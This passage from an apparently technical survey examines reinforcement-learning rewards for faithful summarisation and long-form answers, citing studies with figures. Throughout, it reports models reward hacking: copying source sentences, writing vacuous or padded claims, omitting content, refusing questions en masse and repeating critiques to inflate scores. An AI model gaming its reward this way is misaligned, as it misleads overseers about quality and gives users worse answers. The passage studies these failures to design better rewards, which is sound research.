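This combination, known as F1, is low if either part is low, so a short, safe note gets a low reward. The update subtracts the group's mean reward from each note's reward but does not divide by the standard deviation.

On held-out conversations from the same collection, precision rose from 0.844 to 0.899 and recall from 0.646 to 0.692. On ACI-Bench, which the model had not trained on, precision rose from 0.886 to 0.908 and recall from 0.652 to 0.697. A version that set the reward to zero for any note with an F1 below 0.6 did about as well after two passes through the data instead of three. Unlike the summariser of Roit and colleagues, this model became more precise without leaving more out, at least as measured by the scorer.

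That scorer also supplied the reward, so the gains need a separate check. Jhaveri and colleagues used GPT-5 to compare notes from before and after training on ACI-Bench. GPT-5 chose the new notes more often for completeness and brevity, but its choices were almost evenly split on factuality, although the paper's abstract lists factuality among the gains. It did count fewer unsupported statements in the new notes. The evidence for better completeness is therefore stronger than the evidence for better factuality, and neither includes clinicians' ratings.

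*ASCRIBE* (2026), a system for Thai clinical notes, builds on this design, using its completeness and grounding measures as two of five separate rewards.

*Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) describes a competition entry that used the official measure, overlap in medical concepts, as the reward. That makes sense for winning a competition, but it means the official score can't show whether the notes improved in any other way. The team chose DAPO partly because it averages the loss over tokens, since a single reward for a long note is otherwise spread thinly over many words.

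A reward that ignores the source can even make grounding worse. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) used GRPO to train a model to answer medical questions from retrieved evidence, rather than to summarise. When only correct answers earned a reward, the correctness rating rose by 0.60 but the factual support rating fell by 0.43. An overall score combining five ratings still rose from 3.42 to 3.65, hiding the decline. Adding a reward for faithfulness raised factual support from 2.82 to 4.55 with little effect on correctness.

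### A grounding reward in a general-purpose model

Developers of large models also use such rewards, though they publish few details. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from Moonshot AI, describes a reward based on a judge that finds sentences making factual claims without evidence in the text the model was given.

The training algorithm compares each output's reward with the group's mean, again without dividing by the standard deviation. A penalty for exceeding a length budget discourages padding, and an additional loss on hand-picked examples helps prevent forgetting. Pasunuru and Bansal similarly kept part of the ordinary loss on reference summaries.

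The finished model scored 88.5 on FACTS Grounding, a test of whether long answers stick to a given document, compared with 68.3 for DeepSeek-V3 and 86.6 for the best of the other models. On FaithJudge, 92.6% of its summaries were free of hallucinations, slightly below the best result of 93.2%. These are good results for a mid-2025 model, but the models differ in many ways, so the comparisons can't show how much the grounding reward contributed. FACTS Grounding also inspired the design of the judge, so FaithJudge is the more independent test.

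### Rewards without a faithfulness scorer

Since so many problems come from the scorer, some researchers have tried to reward faithfulness without one. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe one such method, CANOE, in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*. They had GPT-4o write passages and 10,000 questions around known facts, so the correct answers were known in advance. In some passages they replaced the fact with a false one, so that only a model that follows the passage gets the answer right.

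For each question, the model writes a long answer and then a short one of a few words. It earns one point if the short answer exactly matches the correct answer and another for using the right format. It earns a third point if it can answer the question correctly when given the long answer in place of the passage. Rewarding only the short answers had taught the model to copy pieces of the passage.

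Summarising improved even though the training data contained no summaries. The share of XSum summaries without any unsupported statement, measured with MiniCheck, which was not used in training, rose from 64.2% to 74.4% for Llama-3-8B and from 63.4% to 72.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. SCOPE, which trained the same two models on XSum itself, reached 70.3% and 68.3%. GPT-4o's ratings of the Llama summaries' quality also rose, from 70.9 to 85.8.

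The third point in this scheme has a gap, however, because a long answer that contains the right fact and an invented detail still leads to the right short answer and earns full marks. *MaxIM* (2026) makes this argument more generally, about summaries rewarded only for helping to predict something. The prediction usually needs just a small part of the text, so many different summaries support it equally well and earn the same reward. A policy held close to its starting model then fills the remaining space with text that is plausible under that model.

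*High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to summarise what a service knows about a user, and tried several rewards based on how well the summary predicts the user's behaviour. Rewarding the log-probability of the correct prediction was especially prone to reward hacking. The summaries concentrated on the user's recent activities, the most decisive evidence, and used little from the other sources.

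Another option is to leave faithfulness out of the reward and use it only for evaluation. *Beyond Overlap Metrics* (2026) trained dialogue summarisers with GRPO, using rewards based on overlap with the reference, similarity in meaning, length and adherence to written principles, and measured faithfulness separately. A rise in the faithfulness score is more credible when training does not directly optimise it, but the policy then gets no direct reward for being faithful.

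## When the model learns to copy

A sentence copied from the source nearly always passes a faithfulness check, because the source says the same thing. Training on a faithfulness score can therefore teach a model to copy. The clearest evidence comes from Pham and colleagues, who studied long answers that language models write from retrieved passages. Summarising is a similar task, but applying their results to it is an inference.

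### Why copied sentences pass

Copying does prevent errors. Pham and colleagues counted a word as copied if it belonged to a run of at least five words that also occurred in the passages, and a sentence as copied if at least half its words were. They applied this to 131,087 sentences from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers in which people had marked the unsupported parts. Errors appeared in 1.9% of the copied sentences and 12.2% of the others. The error rate was 13.7% in the tenth of sentences with the least copying and 0.6% in the tenth with the most. The comparison did not use an automatic scorer.

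Scorers may themselves favour summaries that copy words from the source. Many rely on entailment models, which are known to be biased towards predicting entailment when word overlap is high. *Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) defines word overlap as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. "The residents thanked the council" has complete overlap with "The council thanked the residents" but doesn't follow from it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) tested entailment models on pairs with complete overlap to identify models that rely on the words alone.

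The effect extends beyond exact copies. Pham and colleagues took sentences the models had written themselves and sorted them into three groups by their similarity to the closest passage sentence. The scorer accepted 74.8% of the least similar group, 86.2% of the middle one and 91.4% of the most similar. Close paraphrases probably also contain fewer errors, so these figures don't show how much of the difference is bias.

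The same pattern appears in summaries. *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) compared summarisers trained on the Gigaword news collection and found that those with higher average coverage tended to get higher scores from every faithfulness scorer tested. In *GenerationPrograms* (2025), extracted summaries had the highest MiniCheck scores, while abstractive ones were closest to the reference answers.

### How copying raises the score

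Suppose an answer has *n* sentences, of which *n*ᶜ are copied and *n*ᵃ are the model's own. The scorer supports a share *s*ᶜ of the copied sentences and a share *s*ᵃ of the model's own. The usual reward *R* is the share of all sentences that the scorer supports:

*R* = (*n*ᶜ*s*ᶜ + *n*ᵃ*s*ᵃ) / *n*

With ρ = *n*ᶜ/*n* for the copied share of sentences, this becomes

*R* = ρ*s*ᶜ + (1 − ρ)*s*ᵃ = *s*ᵃ + ρ(*s*ᶜ − *s*ᵃ)

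If the scorer marks 90% of the model's own sentences and 98% of copied ones as supported, a summary with 40% of its sentences copied scores 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.98 = 0.932 on average. Raising the copied share to 70% lifts the average score to 0.956, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable than before.

The model can also raise its reward by deleting sentences it wrote itself. If an answer has four copied sentences and six of the model's own, removing five of the six cuts the answer in half but raises the copied share to 0.8 and the expected score to 0.964.

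Pham and colleagues sampled answers from four models on four sets of questions and found that the scorer rejected the models' own sentences between 1.8 and 8.1 times as often as copied ones. The scorer therefore favours copied sentences even before a model is trained on its scores. Picking the highest-scoring of eight answers increased copying for every model and every set of questions, so anyone who reranks summaries by faithfulness should expect some increase too.

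### What happened in training

Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, to maximise this reward. The table shows the results on ASQA, a set of factual questions that need long answers. The scorer accepts "empty" sentences based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The table gives these as a percentage of the model's own supported sentences. Exact match is the percentage of the known short answers that appear in the text.

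| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |

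Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum but made the answers much worse. By the end, 81.0% of them consisted entirely of copied sentences, up from 15.4% before training. Copying alone can't explain the whole rise in the reward. Before training, the scorer rejected 4.2% of the sentences this model copied on ASQA, so a fully copied answer would have scored about 95.8. The model must also have learned to copy sentences that the scorer was less likely to reject, which is easier in an answer of 14 words.

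A model can also score highly without copying. Llama-3.1-8B reached a reward of 99.8 while its copied share fell to 4.6%. It had learned to write sentences like "A film was made", and its exact match was 0.5.

### Why the penalties failed

At GRPO's usual strength of 0.04, the KL penalty held copying at its original level, but the model refused more than twice as many questions and wrote shorter, emptier answers. Under the formula for the best policy, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds against another by exp(0.1/0.04), or about 12, whatever the reason for the higher reward. Pham and colleagues argue that a stronger penalty would only reduce the use of the shortcut and the gain in reward together. This follows from the formula, but they did not test a stronger penalty.

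The copy penalty targets copying more directly. It subtracts λ times the copied share of words from the reward, where λ is the difference between *s*ᶜ and *s*ᵃ (0.071 for this model). By the formula above, a copied sentence then gets no more reward than one the model writes itself. With the penalty, copying fell to 11.8%, but the model refused to answer 64.5% of the questions.

Refusals received high rewards because "The passages do not contain the answer" copies nothing, and the scorer must have accepted most such sentences, since the average reward stayed at 92.0. Across all four models and five sets of questions, 47.2% of the refusals after this training were wrong, because the passages answered the question at least in part.

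Neither penalty fixes the basic problem, which is that the reward credits any sentence the scorer can't reject. When one kind of safe sentence is penalised, the policy switches to another.

GRPO adds another problem because it gives every token in an answer the same advantage. A copied sentence in a high-scoring answer therefore becomes more likely, and a good original sentence in a low-scoring answer becomes less likely. Among the sentences whose probability GRPO would change, Pham and colleagues found that it would make 72.0% of the copied ones more likely, compared with 75.5% of the model's own supported, non-empty ones and 58.8% of the empty ones. The first two figures are so close that the training signal can hardly steer the model away from copying.

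### Giving credit only for the model's own sentences

The remedy that Pham and colleagues propose is called Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC). It scores each sentence separately with three tests:

1. **Copying.** A copied sentence, by the definition above, earns nothing.
2. **Vacuity.** The scorer checks the sentence against the question instead of the passages. If the probability of support is 0.5 or more, the sentence needs no evidence and earns nothing.
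3. **Support.** The scorer checks the sentence against the passages. If the probability of support *p* is above 0.5, the sentence earns 1 − ln *p* / ln 0.5, and otherwise nothing.

The last formula gives a credit of 0.58 for *p* = 0.75, 0.85 for *p* = 0.9 and 1 for *p* = 1. A sentence that barely passes the scorer therefore gets much less credit than one with *p* close to 1.

In the second change, ASC computes a separate advantage for each sentence. It takes the sentence's credit, subtracts the mean credit of all the sentences in all the answers to the question, divides by the standard deviation of those credits, and gives the result only to that sentence's tokens. As an invented example, take the article about the council and its 120 homes. Suppose the question is what the council decided about housing, and the model has written two answers of three sentences each.

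| Answer | Sentence | *p* | Credit | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage in ASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (A sentence copied from the article) | 0.99 | 0 | +1.00 | −0.97 |
| 1 | The council made a decision about housing. | 0.98 | 0 | +1.00 | −0.97 |
| 1 | It backed 120 homes even though residents objected. | 0.90 | 0.85 | +1.00 | +1.12 |
| 2 | Councillors gave permission for 120 homes. | 0.95 | 0.93 | −1.00 | +1.31 |
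| 2 | Building will start next year. | 0.10 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.97 |
| 2 | Local people had opposed the plan. | 0.75 | 0.58 | −1.00 | +0.47 |

GRPO treats the first answer as perfect and the second as having one error, so it reinforces the copied sentence and the empty one and discourages two good sentences. ASC handles all six sentences correctly. Any sentence that fails a test has the lowest advantage in its group, and that advantage is negative as long as at least one sentence earns credit. A refusal that fails the vacuity or support test gains nothing, and deleting a good sentence doesn't benefit the rest, except through small changes in the group's average.

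The extra cost is modest. ASC needs no additional model, only one more call to the scorer for each sentence of the model's own.

### How well it worked

Pham and colleagues trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 3,689 questions and tested each on five sets of questions, three of which were not used in training. They used one scorer for the reward and different ones for evaluation. A larger language model, Gemma-4-31B, judged whether the models' own sentences were supported.

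In the median combination, ASC reduced the error rate of the model's own sentences by 38% and increased the number of those sentences that were supported per answer by 46%. The averages for Qwen3.5-9B over the five sets compare ASC with other methods. The "sentence reward" also compares sentences one by one but gives full credit to every supported sentence, even copied or empty ones.

| Training | Own sentences with errors | Own supported sentences per answer | Words copied | Refusals | Length in words |
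|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28.1% | 4.9% | 97 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27.2% | 23.3% | 83 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6.2% | 79.7% | 29 |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.2 | 30.9% | 11.8% | 92 |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 0.2% | 109 |

The copy penalty gives by far the lowest error rate, but only because the model declines to answer four out of five questions. The error rate for the model's own sentences therefore means little unless we also know how many it still writes.

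ASC's advantage is more in this count than in the error rate. On the other three models, the sentence reward had a slightly lower average error rate than ASC, for example 10.7% against 10.9% on Llama-3.1-8B. But the sentence reward also made those models copy between 3 and 9.5 points more than before training, while ASC made them copy less and write more.

Choosing the method with the highest ordinary faithfulness score would have meant choosing the wrong one. Averaged over the 20 combinations, the score was 83.5 before training, 90.6 with ASC, and 92.7 with GRPO and a KL penalty.

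Human annotators confirmed the improvement but found it smaller. For each of 250 questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, they checked one random sentence of the model's own from before training and one from after. They found 33.2% of the sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after, a difference that would arise by chance about once in a hundred trials. This is a 25% reduction, compared with the 38% that the automatic judge found for the same model and questions.

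People also compared whole answers. They preferred ASC's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original model's in 12, and the rest were ties. This difference could be due to chance. Two language models used as judges rated the answers about equal. ASC thus seems to make answers more reliable without making them worse, but there is no strong evidence that readers like them better.

### Which parts matter

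Pham and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time on Qwen3.5-9B. Without the copy test, the copied share of words rose to 33.3%, above the original 28.1%. Without the vacuity test, the share of empty sentences rose from 13.3% to 19.1%, and the error rate on ExpertQA, one of the unseen question sets, rose from 3.7% to 7.5%. When they used GRPO's advantage for whole answers, the model wrote slightly more supported sentences (3.3 per answer instead of 3.0) but made more errors on four of the five sets.

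Replacing the graded credit with a yes or no raised the error rate on all five sets, by 0.3 to 0.7 points. Those differences are small, and most variants had only one training run, so the evidence for graded credit is weaker than the evidence for the copy and vacuity tests.

### Limits, and what carries over to summaries

The copy test only matches strings, so a model could change every fifth word of a source sentence and the test wouldn't count the result as a copy. The trained models didn't do this. In 17 of the 20 combinations they wrote fewer near-copies than before training, and fewer of their sentences fell just below the threshold for copying. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might still learn to do it.

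ASC also discourages correct refusals. The original models refused 575 times, and in 85.4% of these cases the passages didn't contain the answer. After training with ASC, the models answered most of those questions, but the judge usually preferred the original refusal to the new answer. A system that has to refuse when the passages lack the answer would need a separate reward for doing so. All the models had at most 9 billion parameters, so the behaviour of much larger ones is unknown.

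Developers can use the copy and support tests unchanged on summaries, but the vacuity test requires a question, which a summary doesn't have. They could instead compare each sentence with the headline, or with another article on the same subject, to see whether it contains anything specific to this document. Pham and colleagues tested neither comparison. When every summary is a single sentence, as on XSum, comparing sentences is the same as comparing summaries, so only the tests would make a difference.

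Not every summariser learns to copy. The XSum model of Roit and colleagues copied only slightly more after training, probably because it had started from abstractive references and copying long sentences would have been a large departure from them. The models of Choi and colleagues, in contrast, copied more with each round. A model that already copies a lot is probably at greater risk, because training can only reinforce the kinds of summary it already writes sometimes.

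### The case for copying

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, take the opposite view and train models to copy more. Like Pham and colleagues, they start from the observation that models that copy more from the passages hallucinate less, in their case on 839 questions from RAGTruth. They argue that rephrasing introduces errors, and that copying also lets readers find the passage in the source.

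They first tried three ways of prompting a model to copy. The first picks relevant sentences and puts them in order, the second adds short transitions between them, and the third has a "reviewer" ask a "writer" for revisions until the answer copies enough. With Qwen2.5-72B, the average faithfulness score was 90.5 for the third method and 72.5 for an ordinary instruction to stick to the passages. However, the scores came from MiniCheck and AlignScore, which would favour copied text in any case.

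They then used high-copying responses to train smaller models with DPO. For each of 365 questions, a language model wrote six responses, three of them with the copying prompts. Automatic checks removed responses that were unfaithful, copied too little, strayed from the question or read badly, and a tournament between the rest picked the preferred one. Where the correct answer was known, they added it to the end of the preferred response and added wrong answers to the other high-copying responses.

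The main test was FaithEval, where the passages contradict well-known facts and the model has to answer according to the passages. Accuracy was 92.8% for Llama-3-8B, 89.3% for Mistral-7B and 92.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, 12.2 to 24.5 points above the best competing method.

These gains probably overstate the benefit of copying. Of the 365 training questions, 241 came from FaithEval (the test used the other 759), while the strongest competitor had trained on a different collection. The largest gain, 24.5 points, was on Llama-3.1-8B, where the comparison included no other trained method. On ConFiQA, which was new to the model, the trained Llama-3-8B still scored 5 to 9 points higher than the best competitor that hadn't trained on ConFiQA either.

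Without the added answers, accuracy often fell close to that of the untrained model. Leaving out the high-copying texts also lowered accuracy, so copying did contribute. But in the main test the model only had to choose an option, so the result shows that it relies more on the passages, not that it writes text with fewer errors.

Long and colleagues accept that a model can copy too much, and they distinguish this "blind" copying from the "rational" copying of their own model. A competing method, CoCoLex, had a coverage of 0.99 and a density of 50 with Llama-3-8B, so it reproduced long stretches of the passages. Its reasoning mentioned the correct answer in only 17.9% of cases on FaithEval. Long and colleagues' model had a coverage of 0.84 and a density of 10.5, and its reasoning mentioned the correct answer in 37.2% of cases.

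The method helps less when the passages don't clearly answer the question. On medical questions where experts had readily agreed on the answer, accuracy for Llama-3-8B rose from 75.5% to 86.9%. Where the experts had at first disagreed, it rose only from 48.9% to 51.3%, and for Llama-3.1-8B it fell slightly. In such cases the passages may contain no sentence worth copying. The method also depends on the passages containing the answer, and it repeats any mistakes in them.

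### Copied sentences can still mislead

A copied sentence may be accurate on its own, but its meaning can change when the sentences around it are missing. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) examined 1,600 summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles from 16 systems that only extract text. In one article, most climbers fail to reach the top of Mount Everest but leave their rubbish behind, and "that's why" an Indian army team plans to collect it. One system kept the sentences about the climbers failing and the army team but dropped the one about rubbish, so its summary suggests that the team is going because most climbers fail.

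They found at least one problem in 30.3% of the summaries. Most were less serious than the Everest case. In 15.4% of the summaries, a word such as "he" or "that" had no clear reference, and in 10.7% a sentence began with something like "but" without the context it needed. The source still strictly supports such sentences. In 3.9% of the summaries, a word referred to the wrong thing, and 1.1% contained false connections between sentences.

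Existing scorers mostly missed these problems. FactCC, DAE and QuestEval had little or no correlation with the human labels, and BERTScore had the highest, at 0.37. A policy that learns to copy scattered sentences can therefore introduce errors that its reward doesn't reflect. Taking the first three sentences of the article caused the fewest problems, because those sentences usually belong together.

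### When to copy and when to rephrase

Pham et al. and Long et al. agree that copied text contains fewer errors. They disagree about whether a model should be rewarded for copying, which depends on what the reader needs.

Copying is appropriate when the exact wording matters or readers must be able to check every statement, as with contracts, dosage instructions or research literature. In these cases, a system can rule out invented wording. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that answers questions about research papers only with passages taken word for word from them.

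A model that copies must still choose the right passages. On 100 pairs of a question and a section of a paper, their best model reached an F1 score of 53.6 for picking the same words as human annotators, and the best large language model reached 48.7. The scores are low partly because the choice is subjective, but an answer with no invented words can still use the wrong passages.

Ordinary faithfulness rewards seem to serve applications that prefer quotation less well than Pham and colleagues claim. In their own results, plain GRPO produced quotations so short that the share of correct answers they contained fell by more than a third. A system for quoting also needs a reward for finding the passages that answer the question.

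A summary has to rephrase its source when it combines facts from different parts of a document, explains it to people outside the field, or fits a long article into one sentence. No sentence in the source does this, so the summary depends on how reliable the model's own sentences are, and the ordinary score is a poor measure of that if copying has increased. *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) compares the situation to a search engine that achieves high precision by returning very few results. For summaries that need rephrasing, a reward like ASC makes more sense than one that counts every supported sentence.

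A third option is to let the model write in its own words and attach a quotation to each claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verifiable by Construction* with 14 language models on 222 questions about medical guidelines. Most models attached an exact quotation to over 90% of their claims, but the quotations often supported only part of the claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied one for 98.0% of its claims, and these fully supported 37.1%. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%.

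Most of the unsupported claims had support elsewhere in the same guideline sections. When the researchers searched those sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims for Claude Opus 5 rose to 85.1%. A summariser that backs each claim with a quotation would need each claim checked against its quotation alone, since a check against the whole document would accept a correct claim with a quotation that doesn't prove it.

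## When the model says less or drifts off the point

Besides copying, a model can avoid errors by leaving out anything that might be wrong, or by adding statements that are sure to be judged supported because they say little or have nothing to do with the main points. Both tactics raise the score if it is the share of supported statements.

### The arithmetic of omission

Suppose a summary makes ten claims and the source supports eight, so the score is 0.8. If the model drops the two unsupported claims and five of the supported ones, three claims remain and the score is 1.0. Dropping only the two unsupported claims would also have given 1.0, so losing the five supported claims doesn't lower the score.

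A model can drop supported claims because it learns only which kinds of claim are risky, not exactly which ones the scorer will reject. Removing a supported claim on its own lowers the score slightly, for example from 8/10 to 7/9, but removing any claim that is less likely to be supported than the average raises the expected score. If three of ten claims have a 99% chance of support, five have 85% and two have 40%, the expected score is the average of these chances, 0.80. Dropping the two riskiest claims raises it to 0.90. The five claims at 85% are then below average, so dropping them too raises it to 0.99.

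Padding the original summary with ten trivial but supported statements also raises its score, to 18/20 or 0.9, even though both errors remain. Ten supported statements about a side issue would have the same effect.

Training can push a model either way. The smallest summariser of Roit and colleagues, for example, wrote summaries half as long as the references.

### Rewards for detail and relevance

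In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to give long answers to factual questions. They scored the answers with VeriScore, which splits each answer into claims and checks them against Google search results. VeriScore therefore measures whether claims are true rather than whether one source document supports them, but it is calculated in the same way as a faithfulness score.

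In an early experiment, someone asked the model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well for precision (the share of claims with support) and for detail, but it contained almost nothing about Wildes.

To prevent this, Chen and colleagues used a reward with three parts. For an answer with *T* claims, of which *F* have support, it is

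*F* / (*T* + 1) + λ × log(1 + *F*) + μ × *W*

The first term is precision, with 1 added so that the formula never divides by zero. The second rewards detail, and the logarithm means each further claim adds less to the score than the one before. In the third, *W* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer over the original model's, and 0 otherwise. The judge is the original Llama model, which compares the answers on overall quality and relevance.

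The table shows averages over six sets of questions. In the last column, GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the original model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
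| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points, but GPT-4o preferred the new answers only 43.5% of the time. A small reward for detail improved both precision and the number of supported claims, but the answers became less useful because the model added true but irrelevant general statements. Rewarding relevance instead raised precision by 23.1 points and produced 23% more supported claims than the original model, and GPT-4o preferred these answers 54.4% of the time.

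When detail had ten times the weight, the answers contained 88% more supported claims than the original ones, but the win rate fell to 45.7%. At that weight, doubling the number of supported claims adds about 0.07 to the reward, more than two thirds of the reward for beating the original answer, so padding again raises the model's reward.

These results are better evidence of drift than of omission. Chen and colleagues write that rewarding factuality alone made answers much shorter, but in the table the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. One likely reason is the 1 in the denominator. In the ten-claim example, it changes the two scores from 0.8 and 1.0 to 0.73 (8/11) and 0.75 (3/4), so cutting the summary to three claims barely raises the score. A single supported claim scores only 0.5. For texts as short as most summaries, the 1 may have much of the same effect as a separate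 reward for detail.

Preference pairs of similar length didn't prevent the problem either. Chen and colleagues also trained a model with DPO on pairs of answers that differed in precision but by no more than 10% in length. Precision rose by 22.8 points, but the win rate was only 37.8%. All these comparisons depend on automatic judges, as no people rated the answers.

### Checking coverage against a list

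With a single source document, one can list in advance what a summary should contain. Jhaveri and colleagues did this for clinical notes and used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, as the reward. In an evaluation using GPT-5, the notes had fewer omissions after training, particularly in the sections on the patient's own account and the treatment plan.

To see how such a reward affects the ten-claim summary, suppose the source contains 12 key facts and each of the eight supported claims states a different one. In the table's last column, a claim counts towards precision only if it is supported and states a key fact.

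| Summary | Share supported | F1 | F1, key facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten claims, eight supported | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Three of the supported claims | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| All eight supported claims | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The original ten plus ten trivial claims | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| The whole source, with 60 claims | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Ordinary F1 scores the complete summary far higher than the three-claim one, which the share of supported claims can't do. But it still rewards trivial claims, and a summary that copies the whole source gets a perfect score. To guard against this, *SUMONE* (2026), which trains a summariser for AI agents' memory, uses a reward that adds precision and recall, then subtracts an amount proportional to the summary's length. This penalty keeps summaries short, but if it is too strong, they leave out too much again.

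How the reward combines precision and recall also matters. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, rewarding either topic precision or coverage of the right topics lowered the other. Combining the two as in F1 balanced them better. It also brought the summaries closer to the references, clearly on a scientific dataset but hardly at all on Multi-News.

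Rewarding coverage alone can make answers much worse in other ways. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions. The reward was the weighted share of checklist items that an answer satisfied, as judged by a language model. Three leading models then compared the original medical answers with those produced after training with a strong judge. When given the checklist, they chose the new answers for 85.8% of the questions. Without it, they chose the original answers for 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

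The checklists help explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, and only 8.6% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. It is much easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could go wrong.

A weak judge makes the problem worse. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge in medical training, the three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the items it newly credited early on and 65% at the end. Its typical mistakes were accepting half of a two-part requirement and crediting a point that the answer only implied. A summariser rewarded for coverage by such a judge could learn to hint at many facts without stating them.

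In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the checklist reward by counting a sentence towards precision only if it is both correct and necessary. Each checklist item is worth one point, split equally among the sentences that address it, so if four sentences address the same item, each gets a quarter of a point. A judge decides how much credit a sentence needs to count as necessary. The reward combines this precision with coverage of the checklist.

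They trained the same Qwen model on medical questions and compared several rewards. GPT-5.4 did the evaluation.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Length relative to original | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1.0 | – |
| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 | 3.1% |
| Judge of the whole answer | 27.5% | 47.5% | 1.5 | 65.4% |
| Coverage and precision | 32.5% | 53.2% | 1.5 | 68.0% |

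The combined reward kept most of the gain in coverage without the long, padded answers. These were answers to questions, not summaries, but training a summariser on coverage alone would also reward it for adding material.

A model can also exploit an F1 reward by repeating itself. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to critique other models' answers and rewarded for matching human critiques. When it was rewarded for recall, it wrote too many critiques. With F1 and longer training, it kept repeating the same critique, presumably because every copy counted as a match. Telling the judge to check for repeated arguments first fixed this. Sharing credit between sentences, as Ryu and colleagues do, should also help.

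### Letting a judge compare whole texts

A judge that reads the whole text can detect omissions, padding and drift without a checklist. In the comparison above, using such a judge as the reward produced answers that GPT-5.4 rated almost as highly as those from the combined reward, and the 2.6-point gap could be due to chance. But these answers covered fewer of the points on the checklist, so a highly rated answer can still omit things that matter.

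The more serious risk is that such a judge overlooks errors. Chen and colleagues also tested existing models and found that GPT-4o preferred the answers of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, to those of the related Qwen-2.5-32B in 68.0% of cases, although only 38.3% of QwQ's claims were supported, against 51.4% of Qwen-2.5's. QwQ's answers were more detailed, which may have made them look better. A policy trained only on such a judge's verdicts could therefore learn to write more detailed but less accurate text, so the verdicts have to be combined with a faithfulness score.

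### All-or-nothing rewards

Another remedy is to give the full reward to any text in which the scorer finds no errors, and no reward to the rest. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) does this for answers to questions, with a reward of 1 if the retrieved documents don't contradict the answer and 0 if they do. This removes the incentive to pad, because extra correct statements can't raise the reward and a wrong one reduces it to 0. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which compares this reward with the three-part one, describes the all-or-nothing version as sparse but robust.

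All-or-nothing rewards still favour omitting claims, especially when the model is unreliable. If each claim has an 80% chance of being supported and errors are independent, a three-claim summary is fully supported 51% of the time and a ten-claim one 11%. If the model writes both lengths equally often, 83% of the rewarded summaries are short. If each claim instead has a 98% chance, the short ones make up only 54%. These rewards are therefore safer for a model that seldom makes mistakes.

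They also depend on what counts as an error. If only contradictions count, a summariser could add invented names and places that the documents never mention. Such small additions made up most of the remaining errors in Roit and colleagues' best model. A summariser therefore needs a rule that every claim must have support. An empty summary would still pass unless the threshold also covers completeness. Jhaveri and colleagues gave no reward for an F1 below 0.6, so they would have rejected the three-claim summary, which had an F1 of 0.40.

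### Rewarding good writing only when the text is faithful

In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) combine an all-or-nothing test with a judge of the whole text. They wanted a model that is faithful when it has a source but still good at creative writing, which requires invention.

Their reward model is a version of Qwen3-4B that does both kinds of judging. It learned to find unsupported passages from the summarisation and question-answering parts of RAGTruth, where people had marked such passages, and learned to judge writing from pairs of answers from Arena-Hard, a test in which a language model compares answers. The policy's reward then depends on what this model finds:

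- If it finds no unsupported passage, the text earns 1 point plus a reward for writing quality, which comes from a comparison with a reference answer.
- If it finds any, the text gets no writing reward and loses points in proportion to the share of the text that is unsupported.

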